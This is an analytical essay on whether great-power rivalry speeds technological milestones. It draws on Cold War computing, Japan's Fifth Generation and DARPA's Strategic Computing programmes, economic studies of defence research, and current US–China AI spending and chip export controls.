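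Military orders sped up American computing by a few years, a smaller gain than for the bomb or the Moon landing. Progress did not stall afterward, because private customers had taken over before military interest faded. Forecasters should therefore check whether a supplier can sell government-funded technology to other customers, and whether private buyers already outspend the state. Since AI already has paying customers, a military order for it today would be more like an order for chips after 1967 than one in 1962.

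| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | Real-time reservation system, 1964; large-scale commercial use of chips, 1965; time-sharing services, mid-1960s | Medium-sized computer using chips, 1972–73 |
| Date without rivalry | About 1967–70 for real-time systems, 1967–71 for chips, early 1970s for time-sharing | About 1969–73, by buying or licensing Western machines |
| Change in spending | From $15–20 million a year on all government computing in 1950 to $8–12 billion on SAGE alone by 1963 | Low priority until the late 1960s; Ryad then involved 70 to 80 research and production organisations |
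| When rivalry eased | Détente in the 1970s made little difference, because private buyers already dominated | Détente brought more contact and imports, but the lag remained |

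## Is the goal within reach of known methods? The machine intelligence race of the 1980s

SAGE and the first chips were hard to make, but the engineers who took on the work knew roughly how to do it. In the 1980s, governments funded efforts to build computers that could see, follow speech and reason like an expert, which nobody knew how to make. Japan began in 1982, and the United States and Britain soon followed, which makes this the closest earlier parallel to a state race for AI. None of the three programmes reached the milestone of a machine that does such work routinely outside the laboratory.

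### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) called its project Fifth Generation Computer Systems. The four earlier generations of computer differed in their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense chips, while the fifth was meant to stand out for its ability to store knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had written about the project ten years earlier, wrote that Japan also wanted to raise its prestige by answering the charge that it only exploited other countries' ideas. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

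The researchers based the project on logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps a computer must take. A logic program lists facts and rules, such as "X is Z's grandparent if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and the computer looks for a chain of rules that answers a question. A machine can try many rules at once, so the work seemed ideal for parallel computing, in which many processors share a job. But it is hard to coordinate hundreds of processors while each explores a different possibility. The project's languages therefore made the machine choose one rule when several fitted and drop the rest. Programs then ran well in parallel, but they lost the automatic search through alternatives that had made logic attractive for AI.

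By 1992 the project had built parallel machines with about 1,000 processors between them, which could make more than 100 million logical inferences a second, the bottom of its planners' target range. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited the project with showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software together, and that parallelism brought enormous gains. At the final evaluation workshop, one logic programmer after another urged MITI's officials to continue the project. Shapiro was sceptical of the workshop and compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare". Companies did not adopt the machines, because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do similar work for less money. However fast a computer draws conclusions, somebody also has to supply the facts, and the project had no easy way to do that.

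### Two rivals, one budget

The American reply, Strategic Computing, came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for the ARPANET when it was called ARPA. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman (2002) in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

Robert Kahn, who ran computing research at DARPA, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. His first draft of the plan, in September 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan, which had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade. His draft of May 1983 cited the Soviet Union instead. Japan might take sales from American companies, while the Soviet Union was a military rival, well behind in computing but with larger forces, which smarter weapons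 could help to offset. The published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), used both arguments, promising new defences against "massed forces" and access to enormous new commercial markets.

Congress cared more about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whose work DARPA had long funded, warned its members that the Japanese were about to dominate AI. A senior congressional aide told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year. Cooper had been to Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong path, so unlike the physicists who had warned of a German bomb, he did not believe in the threat. He used it anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted later.

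The commercial rivalry also drew in private money. American companies set up a joint research firm, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which spent $300 million over eight years. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. Britain answered Japan with the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and supported joint work by universities and companies but did not aim to build a single machine.

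The military rivalry shaped what DARPA promised. Kahn wanted to fund research and let the uses emerge, because nobody could say in advance what it would produce or when. Cooper thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products, and Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes his success in Washington to his willingness to name specific ones. He got one showpiece for each service.

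A Defense Science Board panel endorsed the programme in 1984, but two of its members doubted that AI was as ready as the plan implied. One of them, Frederick Brooks, had led the software work for IBM's System/360. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved, and recommended small, powerful computers of the kind the market was already improving.

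### What the showpieces achieved

| | What DARPA planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Army: autonomous land vehicle | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h on a test road in 1987; cancelled in 1988 |
| Air Force: pilot's assistant | Understand a pilot's speech, watch the aircraft's systems and suggest tactics, all in real time | Worked in simulators; never entered service |
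| Navy: battle manager | Guess the enemy's intentions, simulate responses and write the battle plan, using about 20,000 rules | Pacific Fleet staff used parts of it for narrower jobs |

The land vehicle was the most publicised of the three. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984 and first demonstrated the vehicle, a windowless box on eight wheels, the following May. It followed a road for about a kilometre at 3.5 km/h, slower than most people walk. In the summer of 1987 it made the first cross-country drive in which a vehicle chose its own route. That November it met the year's target, with a top speed of 20 km/h, and steered around plastic dustbins placed in its way.

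The vehicle kept to its timetable but remained far from the goal. The program that found the edges of the road gave different results from month to month, because shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles all interfered with it. One version assumed that the ground was flat. Another could handle hills but not bends, and a third handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Roland and Shiman partly blame the demonstrations, because Martin's engineers had to be ready for a fixed date, so they chose safe components and had little time to test researchers' new ideas. After experts visited the site in November 1987, DARPA dropped the yearly targets, and five months later it cancelled the project. The Army, the intended user, had shown little interest in the vehicle.

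The naval project did best, and its methods were the least ambitious. DARPA installed a test system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data as the real command centre and improved it in response to officers' complaints. One of its programs tracked which ships were ready for action and helped to allocate them, which was useful but far short of planning a battle.

### Why the rules did not scale

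All three showpieces depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. A medical system might have a rule that if a patient has certain symptoms and a certain test result, a particular infection is likely. Engineers interviewed specialists to write the rules. In 1983 a typical system had about 2,000 rules and applied 50–100 of them a second. DARPA calculated that the land vehicle would need 6,500 rules running at 7,000 a second, and the programme later aimed for 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second.

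Faster computers could solve the speed problem, but they could not write the rules or make them consistent. Any new rule may conflict with one already there. Going from 2,000 rules to 30,000 raises the number of pairs that might conflict from about 2 million to about 450 million, a 225-fold increase for 15 times as many rules. Rules also don't cover cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

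DARPA hoped to get round this with a general-purpose expert system that users could fill with knowledge of any subject. It hired two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Both solved parts of the problem, but neither could make the parts work together, and both went back to writing custom software for individual clients.

Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had already argued that AI lacked any "unifying principles of self organization" and that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks. He ended the agency's support for both companies' tools. The best evidence that he was right comes from Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's work and had strong reason to disagree. Hayes-Roth wrote in 1993 that the existing technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

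Speech recognition, by contrast, met its original target. By the end of Strategic Computing, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from speakers they had not been trained on. DARPA had stopped funding speech recognition in the 1970s for lack of progress, but researchers then changed their approach. They used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to correspond to each part of a word, and text to estimate which words tend to follow one another, such as "right" rather than "write" after "turn". These programs improved with more examples and faster computers, while those built on hand-written rules mostly did not. Machine vision gained the least from extra computing power.

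### What survived

By the time the programme ended in 1993, DARPA had shifted its focus from machine intelligence to "high performance computing", aimed at a list of hard scientific calculations. The programme's main legacy was parallel computing. Strategic Computing had paid for several designs, including the Connection Machine, which had thousands of simple processors, and Carnegie Mellon University's Warp, which was later used on the land vehicle. Researchers learned a great deal about dividing a calculation among processors. But Japan was working on the same problem, and cheap microprocessors were making parallel machines attractive to everyone, so the programme probably brought parallel computing forward by no more than a few years. The chips that train most AI models today descend from graphics processors for video games, so they came more from the market that Brooks wanted to rely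 on than from Strategic Computing.

The land vehicle also had a successor. Carnegie Mellon had built its own test van with DARPA money, partly because Martin's vehicle was always busy with demonstrations. A later version reached 100 km/h on a motorway using a neural network, a program that learns from examples, although Strategic Computing's managers had had a low opinion of neural networks. In October 2005, 12 years after Strategic Computing ended, five driverless vehicles finished a 212 km desert race that DARPA organised. Their task was easier than the Army's scouting mission because they had a mapped route to follow.

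### How close is the parallel?

AGI sceptics can find considerable support in this history. DARPA's planners also thought they were scaling up known methods. They took programs that worked in the laboratory, calculated how many rules and instructions a real vehicle would need, and asked for the money. The vehicle passed its tests every year, but its software remained too specialised to work outside the test site. Anyone who says AI now needs only more money and computing power is repeating a claim that well-informed people made in 1983.

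But the planners had very little evidence for that claim, because nobody had seen an expert system become more general as it grew. Today's developers have seen neural networks improve steadily with more data and more training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). One basic design now handles text, images and speech, which makes it much closer to the general-purpose system that Teknowledge and IntelliCorp could not build.

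AI researchers in the 1980s also lacked the computing power and training data that later systems relied on. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, treats computing power as the limit on Strategic Computing. DARPA wanted a vision computer that could carry out 10–100 billion instructions a second, when the best conventional machines managed 30–40 million. If the agency had received a machine at the top of that range in 1983 and run it day and night for ten years, it would have completed about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. There was also no internet full of text and pictures to learn from. No budget that Congress might have approved out of fear of Japan could have supplied the necessary computing power or data. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly concludes that the time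 was not yet ripe for many of the goals.

Besides more computing power, DARPA needed a method for turning that power into greater ability, and it had one only in speech recognition. With a far faster machine in 1983, the agency would probably have run more rules.

A forecaster can apply the same distinction to AI by listing what current systems still do badly and checking whether each weakness shrinks as developers add computing power and data. If it does, money from a rivalry can bring AGI sooner. If it doesn't, more money will mostly buy better demonstrations, as it did for the land vehicle. Most of the evidence since about 2020 shows weaknesses shrinking, so the analogy with the 1980s is weaker than it looks. It gives more reason to distrust staged demonstrations than to expect AI to stall.

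| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Strategic Computing (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | Not reached by 1992; neural networks reached it in the 2020s | Not reached by 1993; neural networks reached it in the 2020s |
| Date without rivalry | About the same; no sign of time gained | About the same; parallel computing perhaps a few years later |
| Change in spending | ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) over ten years | An extra $1 billion over ten years |
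| When rivalry eased | The main project ended in 1992, when its ten years were up | DARPA turned against expert systems in 1987, while both rivalries continued; by 1993 the money had moved to high-performance computing |

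## What the cases and the statistical studies show together

Rivalry probably brought forward six of the thirteen milestones listed here. It doesn't seem to have sped up the other seven, and it may have delayed one of them, the Soviet computer.

| Milestone | Reached | Date without rivalry | Years gained | Change in spending | When rivalry eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | 1945 | 1949 to 1960 | 4 to 15 | From $15 million in three years to over $1.8 billion in the next three | A new rival replaced Germany |
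| Flight on nuclear power | Never | Unknown | None | About $1 billion over 15 years | It did not; the money moved to missiles |
| First crewed Moon landing | 1969 | 1975 to after 2030 | 6 to more than 60 | From 0.9% to 4.4% of the federal budget in five years | Landings stopped in 1972 |
| Crewed return to the Moon | Not yet | About 2028 | None so far | Still below 0.5% of the federal budget | It has not |
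| First supersonic airliner flight | 1968 | Mid-1970s to after 2030 | 6 to more than 60 | Over £1.1 billion on Concorde by 1976 | The United States withdrew in 1971; Concorde production ended in 1979 |
| Supersonic service that pays for itself | Not yet | Unknown | None | Private money only since the 2000s | Concorde retired in 2003 with no successor |
| German synthetic fuel, 100,000 barrels a day | 1944 | Probably never | Cannot be dated | 1.15 billion marks planned from 1936 | Production collapsed with the war effort |
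| American synthetic fuel, same output | Never | Still not reached | None | $16.5 billion available, $1.7 billion committed | Oil prices fell and Congress ended the programme |
| Fusion experiment that breaks even | 2022 | 2027 to 2040 | 5 to 18 | About $3.5 billion for one laser | The laser went ahead as a substitute for weapons tests |
| Fusion power station that pays for itself | Not yet | Unknown | None | US funding peaked in 1977 | Rivals shared results and designed a reactor together |
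| American real-time computing, chips and time-sharing | Mid-1960s | 1967 to early 1970s | 2 to 6 | $8–12 billion on SAGE alone | Private buyers had already taken over |
| Soviet medium-sized computer using chips | 1972–73 | 1969 to 1973 | 0 to −4 | Low until the late 1960s | The lag remained |
| Machine intelligence in routine use | 2020s | About the same | About none | An extra $1 billion in the United States, $417 million in Japan | The money moved to faster computers |

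The cases do not include South Africa's synthetic fuel plants because South Africa was not a great power. They also leave out China's plants. Security was a motive for building those from the start, so nobody can say when China would have built them without it.

### What separates the gains from the stalls

Rivalry brought a first success forward mainly when the science was already known. When the large sums arrived, engineers already understood the science behind the bomb, the Moon rocket, the supersonic airliner and petrol from coal. They lacked factories, test stands and staff, all of which money can buy. Nobody in the 1980s knew how to build a machine that could reason about unfamiliar situations, so similar funding produced only demonstrations. The exception is the laser that first passed fusion break-even. It did so ten years late, but the magnetic machines were progressing even more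 slowly.

Known science was not enough by itself. American companies knew how to make petrol from coal in 1980 and made almost none.

Whether a technology kept advancing after its first success depended on whether it had a lasting buyer. Computing kept advancing after military orders shrank because airlines and banks wanted computers whether or not the Soviet Union had bombers. Armed forces kept buying nuclear weapons. Moon landings and Concorde stalled because only the sponsoring governments were willing to pay their full cost.

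The third condition is that the threat outlasts construction, but the cases suggest it only has to last until the sponsor has spent most of the money, which may be well before the technology works. Germany surrendered before the first bomb test, and Congress cut NASA's budget before the Moon landing, but by then the sponsors had paid for most of the expensive work. The American synthetic fuel programme, by contrast, lost its purpose when it had committed only about a tenth of the money available to it.

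Rivalry sped up technology most where other demand was weakest. Without the race, a Moon landing or a supersonic airliner might still not have happened, so rivalry may have brought each forward by more than sixty years. Businesses badly wanted computers, so rivalry brought those forward by only two to six years. A very large gain is therefore a warning sign, because it usually means that few people would otherwise have paid for the technology, and that lack of demand also causes the stall. AI already has paying customers, so computing is the better guide to it, and suggests that rivalry would bring a small but lasting gain.

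### What thirteen milestones cannot show

These three conditions came from looking at the outcomes, so the same outcomes cannot test them. Anyone with thirteen results and a free choice of explanations can find three that fit. The conditions are worth using because each has a plausible mechanism, but a forecaster should expect them to fail sometimes on new cases.

The cases also cannot give a success rate. Even if the thirteen were a random sample of all the contests in history, six gains would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 75%. But the sample leans towards famous projects, and the cases are not independent. About half come from a single contest, between the United States and the Soviet Union, and several rows describe two milestones of the same technology.

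The weakest figures are the estimates of when each technology would have arrived without rivalry, because they are judgements by people who know what happened. Someone who believes that known science matters will tend to give an early date to a technology whose science was ready, which reduces the estimated time gained from rivalry.

Finally, the cases have no comparison group. Rocket launches became much cheaper while no two states were racing to the Moon, which shows that technology can advance quickly without such a race. A proper test would match technologies of similar difficulty, some with a great-power contest and some without, and compare how long each took. Economists and political scientists have instead assembled large samples of things that are easier to count, such as machines in use, patents and jobs.

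### Competition between states and the spread of technology

The broadest of these samples covers twenty technologies, from railways and telegrams to mobile phones, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad used it to study why many countries adopt new technology quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

Their explanation starts with established firms, which lose money when a new technology arrives and so press governments to block it. A government that gives in becomes weaker than its rivals, and how much this matters depends on how evenly power is spread among states. In their model, a state backs down in a dispute with a much stronger one. If the two are similar in strength, neither backs down, and a small technical advantage can settle the outcome. When power is spread evenly, more states have a rival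 of nearly equal strength, so blocking technology is riskier.

Sweden's parliament had turned down state money for railways for more than 25 years, and some opponents had warned that trains would spread cholera. When the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Sweden took no part, but its politicians began to describe railways as a form of defence and soon approved large public investment. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

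To test the idea across all the countries, Milner and Solstad used a standard measure of how concentrated power is:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states and s is each state's share of the world's power, averaged over total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, steel and energy use. The measure is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has all the power. With ten states, concentration is about 0.27 if five hold 18% each and the other five hold 2% each, and 0.5 if two hold 40% each and the other eight share the rest equally. A world with two dominant powers therefore counts as concentrated, however hostile they are to each other. The actual figure has varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

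Technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the average growth of technology use per person from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the faster rate, a technology becomes ten times as common in about 42 years instead of 55. Changes in concentration also came before changes in adoption, not the other way round.

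The sample has more than 80,000 observations but is less informative than that suggests, because concentration has only one value for the whole world each year. That leaves 188 values, which differ little between neighbouring years. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test on yearly world averages and got a similar result, with concentration alone accounting for about 40% of the variation. Even so, any other slow change that followed the same path over two centuries, such as a swing in world trade, could produce part of the pattern.

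Milner and Solstad studied adoption, meaning how quickly countries take up technologies that already exist. They also looked for a link between concentration and the pace at which people invented the twenty technologies, and found none. Their result therefore bears on how fast AGI might spread after somebody builds it, but not on when somebody will build it.

Second, the result does not imply that rivalry between two dominant powers speeds the spread of technology. Milner and Solstad describe the Cold War as a time when power was very concentrated. In their *Online Appendix*, technology use grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly during the Cold War than at other times, even after they allowed for concentration. Those decades differed in many other ways, so the rivalry may not be the cause. But Milner and Solstad suggest that two dominant powers might slow the spread of technology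 because two sellers can agree to withhold something more easily than ten can. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. China makes more than half the world's steel, so its growth since 2008 has probably made power more concentrated, as measured by steel production.

The same appendix contains some evidence closer to the ordinary meaning of rivalry. Adoption was faster in years with more armed disputes around the world, and slightly faster in countries whose neighbours were raising their military spending. Whether a country was itself at war made no clear difference.

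### Threatened countries and their friends

Mark Zachary Taylor's theory of "creative insecurity" covers invention as well as adoption. He argues that governments support innovation when they fear foreign enemies more than domestic quarrels over who gains and loses from it. *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, a set of slides summarising his work, scores 34 countries on a scale from 1, where domestic tension dominates, to 5, where outside threats dominate. Countries facing greater outside threats tended to have higher innovation rates between 1970 and 2010. Taiwan, South Korea, Israel, Finland and Singapore rose fastest in patents per person, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cite it.

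These are correlations, and the score may partly measure the success it is supposed to explain. Taylor treats few strikes, low inequality and heavy imports of food and energy as signs that outside threats dominate, but a small country may have all three because it is becoming rich through technology.

Many of the threatened countries that did well were also close to the United States, the leading innovator. *National innovation rates* (Taylor 2007) found that countries with closer ties to it, such as imports of machinery, foreign investment and students sent abroad, tended to innovate faster, while domestic institutions such as patent law explained little. Taiwan and South Korea were threatened by their neighbours but could learn from the United States as an ally, so their record doesn't show how a country fares when the technology leader is the threat, as it was for the Soviet Union and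 is now for China.

Taylor's evidence also concerns which countries move closer to the leader. A country can go from few patents to many by mastering what others have already invented, without making any new technology appear sooner.

### What defence and space money bought

Governments at odds with a rival spend more on research, but the extra spending speeds up new technology only if companies don't cut their own research in response. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. Because governments may fund industries that are growing anyway, a simple comparison would mislead. So they replaced the actual figure for each industry's defence research with one predicted from changes in national defence budgets, which depend mainly on military concerns.

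"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5–6% in private research in the same industry, and productivity rose too. This supports the first step in the argument that rivalry speeds up technology, which is that a threat leads to more research. It is weaker evidence that more research brings a technology sooner, since some of the extra spending may only raise the pay of scarce scientists. The estimate also comes from ordinary changes in budgets, so it may not hold for a crash programme.

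The space race was a crash programme, and its effects on industry were smaller than its reputation suggests. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, faced the same difficulty as Moretti and colleagues, because NASA hired the most capable firms it could find and those firms might have grown without it. To address this, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, which describe what a country needed to reach space without reflecting NASA's choice of contractors. They compared the technical terms in those reports with the text of American patents filed before Sputnik to identify which industries in which counties already happened to be working on relevant technology.

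They then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Suppose the electronics firms in one county had been working on antennas before 1958 and those in another had not. If the first group grew faster than the second only after 1958, and other industries in the first county showed no such change, NASA's money is the likely explanation. They found no sign that such groups differed before the race.

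Jobs, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35–50%, as Kantor explains in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But those industries became no more productive, and other industries in the same or neighbouring counties gained nothing measurable. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to output, which Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, compares with the usual 60–80 cents for government spending. *Moonshot*, the working-paper version by Kantor and Whalley (2023), put the figure at $1.60, close to what other researchers had found for ordinary local spending. On either estimate, NASA spending raised output no more than other public spending did.

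The study covers only manufacturing and only NASA's contractors. It leaves out research at universities and NASA's own laboratories, and any benefit to other countries. Kantor and Whalley therefore call their spillover estimates a lower bound.

These findings are consistent with the space race having brought the Moon landing forward by many years. Kantor thinks the race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". This is a historian's judgement, not one of the estimates, but it fits the case. A race can produce a machine decades earlier without raising productivity, so forecasters should not use the size of the economic effects to judge whether a race saved time.

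Wartime research seems to have left more behind. The US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid for work on radar, medicine and much else during the Second World War. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traced every invention OSRD funded and found that the places that received the money became lasting centres of technology, with more new high-tech firms and more jobs until at least the 1970s. Firms and researchers gather where others already are, so a temporary burst of spending can start a cluster that keeps growing. But this is evidence about where innovation took place, not necessarily about the total amount, because a cluster near Boston may have drawn in people who would have done similar work elsewhere.

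The economic historian Alexander Field takes a much less favourable view of the war, arguing in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during mobilisation. Factories switched suddenly to products they had never made, ran short of materials such as rubber, and sometimes stood idle waiting for parts. Workers became much faster at building bombers and cargo ships, but that skill was of little use once the orders stopped. He credits the postwar boom largely to advances made before the war.

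Field's findings and those of Gross and Sampat may both be right, because they cover different things. Gross and Sampat studied OSRD, which paid for research and was a small part of the war effort, while Field's figures mostly reflect factories. Wartime productivity is also hard to measure, because the government was the only buyer of most weapons and they had no ordinary market price. Both accounts fit if the war slowed most of industry while speeding up a few technologies that the military had singled out. The atomic bomb, for example, got priority for steel, electricity and scientists, which delayed other projects, though nobody recorded those delays.

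### When a foreign supplier looks unsafe

Companies may also respond to foreign threats without any government programme. *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether American firms invent more when the countries that supply their industry become unstable. It uses yearly ratings of political risk in 147 countries since 1984, covering dangers such as internal conflict and the seizure of foreign property. For each industry, it weights each country's rating by the share of imports that came from that country before 2000, and it gives extra weight to industries that relied on only a few suppliers.

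When an industry's exposure to supply risk rose by one standard deviation, American patents in that industry rose by about 22%. The response was larger over a decade than over a year. Patents did not rise before the risk did, and risk in countries that bought American exports had no effect, so unsafe supplies do seem to have led to more research. Most of the response came from private firms. Patents that acknowledged government funding also rose, but by less.

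In a wider sample of countries, patenting responded much more strongly when the risk came from a country that was not an ally, and the response was often close to zero when it came from an ally. One reason is that governments are more likely to put up trade barriers when the unstable country is not an ally. Countries that already did a lot of research accounted for most of the effect. Patenting did not clearly fall when the danger passed, whereas spending on the Moon program and synthetic fuel did.

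These results come from a setting closer to great-power rivalry than most, and they suggest that a country cut off from an important import will work harder to replace it. But the replacement usually already exists abroad, so the study is a better guide to how soon a rival catches up than to how soon anyone develops a new technology. Flynn and colleagues compared industries with one another, so some of the 22% may be research that moved from safe industries to exposed ones rather than additional research.

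### What secrecy and broken contact cost

Conflict can damage the exchange of ideas. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their work secret, and it lifted nearly all of those orders when the war ended. Daniel Gross, who also co-wrote the OSRD study, found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) that other inventors built less on the hidden inventions and that fewer of those inventions became products. Firms that had received the orders moved their patenting to other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders did keep the inventions out of public view, as intended.

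The officials picked inventions with military uses, which might have attracted less commercial interest after the war anyway. Gross compared them with similar patents to limit this problem, but he could not remove it completely.

During the First World War, Allied and German scientists stopped receiving each other's journals, and for several years afterward the Allies shut Germans out of international conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists whose fields had depended on the best foreign research with those whose fields had depended mainly on work at home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was greatest for those who had relied on foreign papers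 in the top 1%.

War also disrupted science by sending researchers to the front and cutting their budgets. Comparing scientists in the same country reduces the effect of these disruptions on the results, because those who relied on foreign work and those who did not mostly faced the same shortages. The finding agrees with the history of fusion research before 1958 and of Soviet computing.

This study is the most relevant of all to arrival dates, because it measures new ideas at the frontier and follows some of them into technology. It also shows rivalry slowing progress. An AI laboratory that cannot read its competitors' best work is in a similar position to scientists in 1915, though today's engineers can learn from rivals in ways those scientists could not, such as by testing a rival's product.

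### From research to dates

No study here measures when a frontier technology first worked. Kantor and Whalley, Field, and Gross and Sampat measured growth, jobs and the location of industry, and Milner and Solstad measured diffusion, so a forecaster should not change an arrival date because of any of them. The findings on research effort and on the exchange of ideas can help a forecaster, but only with an assumption about how research turns into progress.

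Suppose a technology needs ten years of work at the normal pace, and a threat raises research in that field by 22%, the figure that Flynn and colleagues found for patents. The work then takes

10 / 1.22<sup>λ</sup> years

where λ measures how well extra research turns into extra speed. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed. The work then takes 8.2 years, which is a gain of 1.8 years. Researchers usually get in each other's way and try the easiest ideas first, so λ is probably lower. At 0.5 the gain is just under one year.

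Secrecy can cancel these gains by cutting contact between researchers. At λ = 1, the whole gain would disappear if every researcher became 18% less productive. At λ = 0.5, a drop of a little under 10% would be enough.

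## What US–China rivalry is doing to AI development

To apply this arithmetic to AGI, a forecaster needs to know how much AI research US–China rivalry has added and how much exchange of ideas it has cut off. Some of this is measurable, starting with spending.

### Money

American investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to a Stanford University index summarised by Caixin Global (2026). That is about 0.9% of US GDP, compared with 0.8% for NASA at the height of Apollo and 0.4% for the Manhattan Project. The figure excludes what large companies spend on their own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment that year, about 1.3% of GDP, mostly for AI. The two sums overlap because AI companies spend much of their investors' money on computing power from cloud companies.

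Companies would probably have funded most of this anyway for commercial reasons. Investment took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when no Chinese model was close to it. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could compete. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. If they had valued Nvidia because of US–China rivalry, news of a strong Chinese competitor should have raised its share price.

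The public spending that rivalry has clearly produced is small compared with NASA's peak budget or private investment in AI. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which Congress passed partly out of fear of China, provided $52.7 billion over five years for semiconductor manufacturing and research. That is about 0.04% of GDP a year, a twentieth of NASA's share at its peak. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the full $800 million would be 0.3% of what investors put into AI companies that year. By contrast, the government bought every chip that American manufacturers sold in 1962.

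Rivalry may also encourage private spending indirectly. Officials who see AI as a contest with China are quicker to approve power plants and data centres, and some lenders may expect the government to rescue a leading AI company if it got into trouble. Nobody has measured this effect, but a tenth of private AI spending would be a generous estimate.

### Has either government started a national project?

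A national project is a government-led AI effort that pools private computing power and staff for a single goal. In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something close to one when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Congress has not created it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also described a race, but it left companies to build the models, and most of its 90 or so measures were instructions for agencies to remove rules, speed up building permits and promote exports of American AI.

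The Genesis Mission comes closest to a centralized national AI project. President Trump ordered it in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where researchers can train models for fields such as fusion and materials. Two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, agreed to take part. But the mission pools the government's own machines, has many goals, and leaves the companies' chips and staff where they are. The order provided no new money.

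American companies therefore still build the leading models separately and in competition with one another. Epoch AI estimated that a national project could bring larger training runs forward by about two years, but the US has not started one, so that speedup has not happened. Transformer found that China has not pooled its computing power either.

### Chip controls that loosened and then tightened

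The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China since they began in October 2022. It tightened them in 2023, and in April 2025 it blocked even the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, before allowing it again that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences by default for the H200, a much stronger chip. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter can send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

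Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that US officials approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that this was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to send. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

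If all of these chips were H200s and one company ran them together for three months at 40% of top speed, they could perform about 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. That is more than five times Epoch AI's estimate for training xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in its data up to December 2025. This is an upper limit, because the approvals cover many buyers and some weaker chips.

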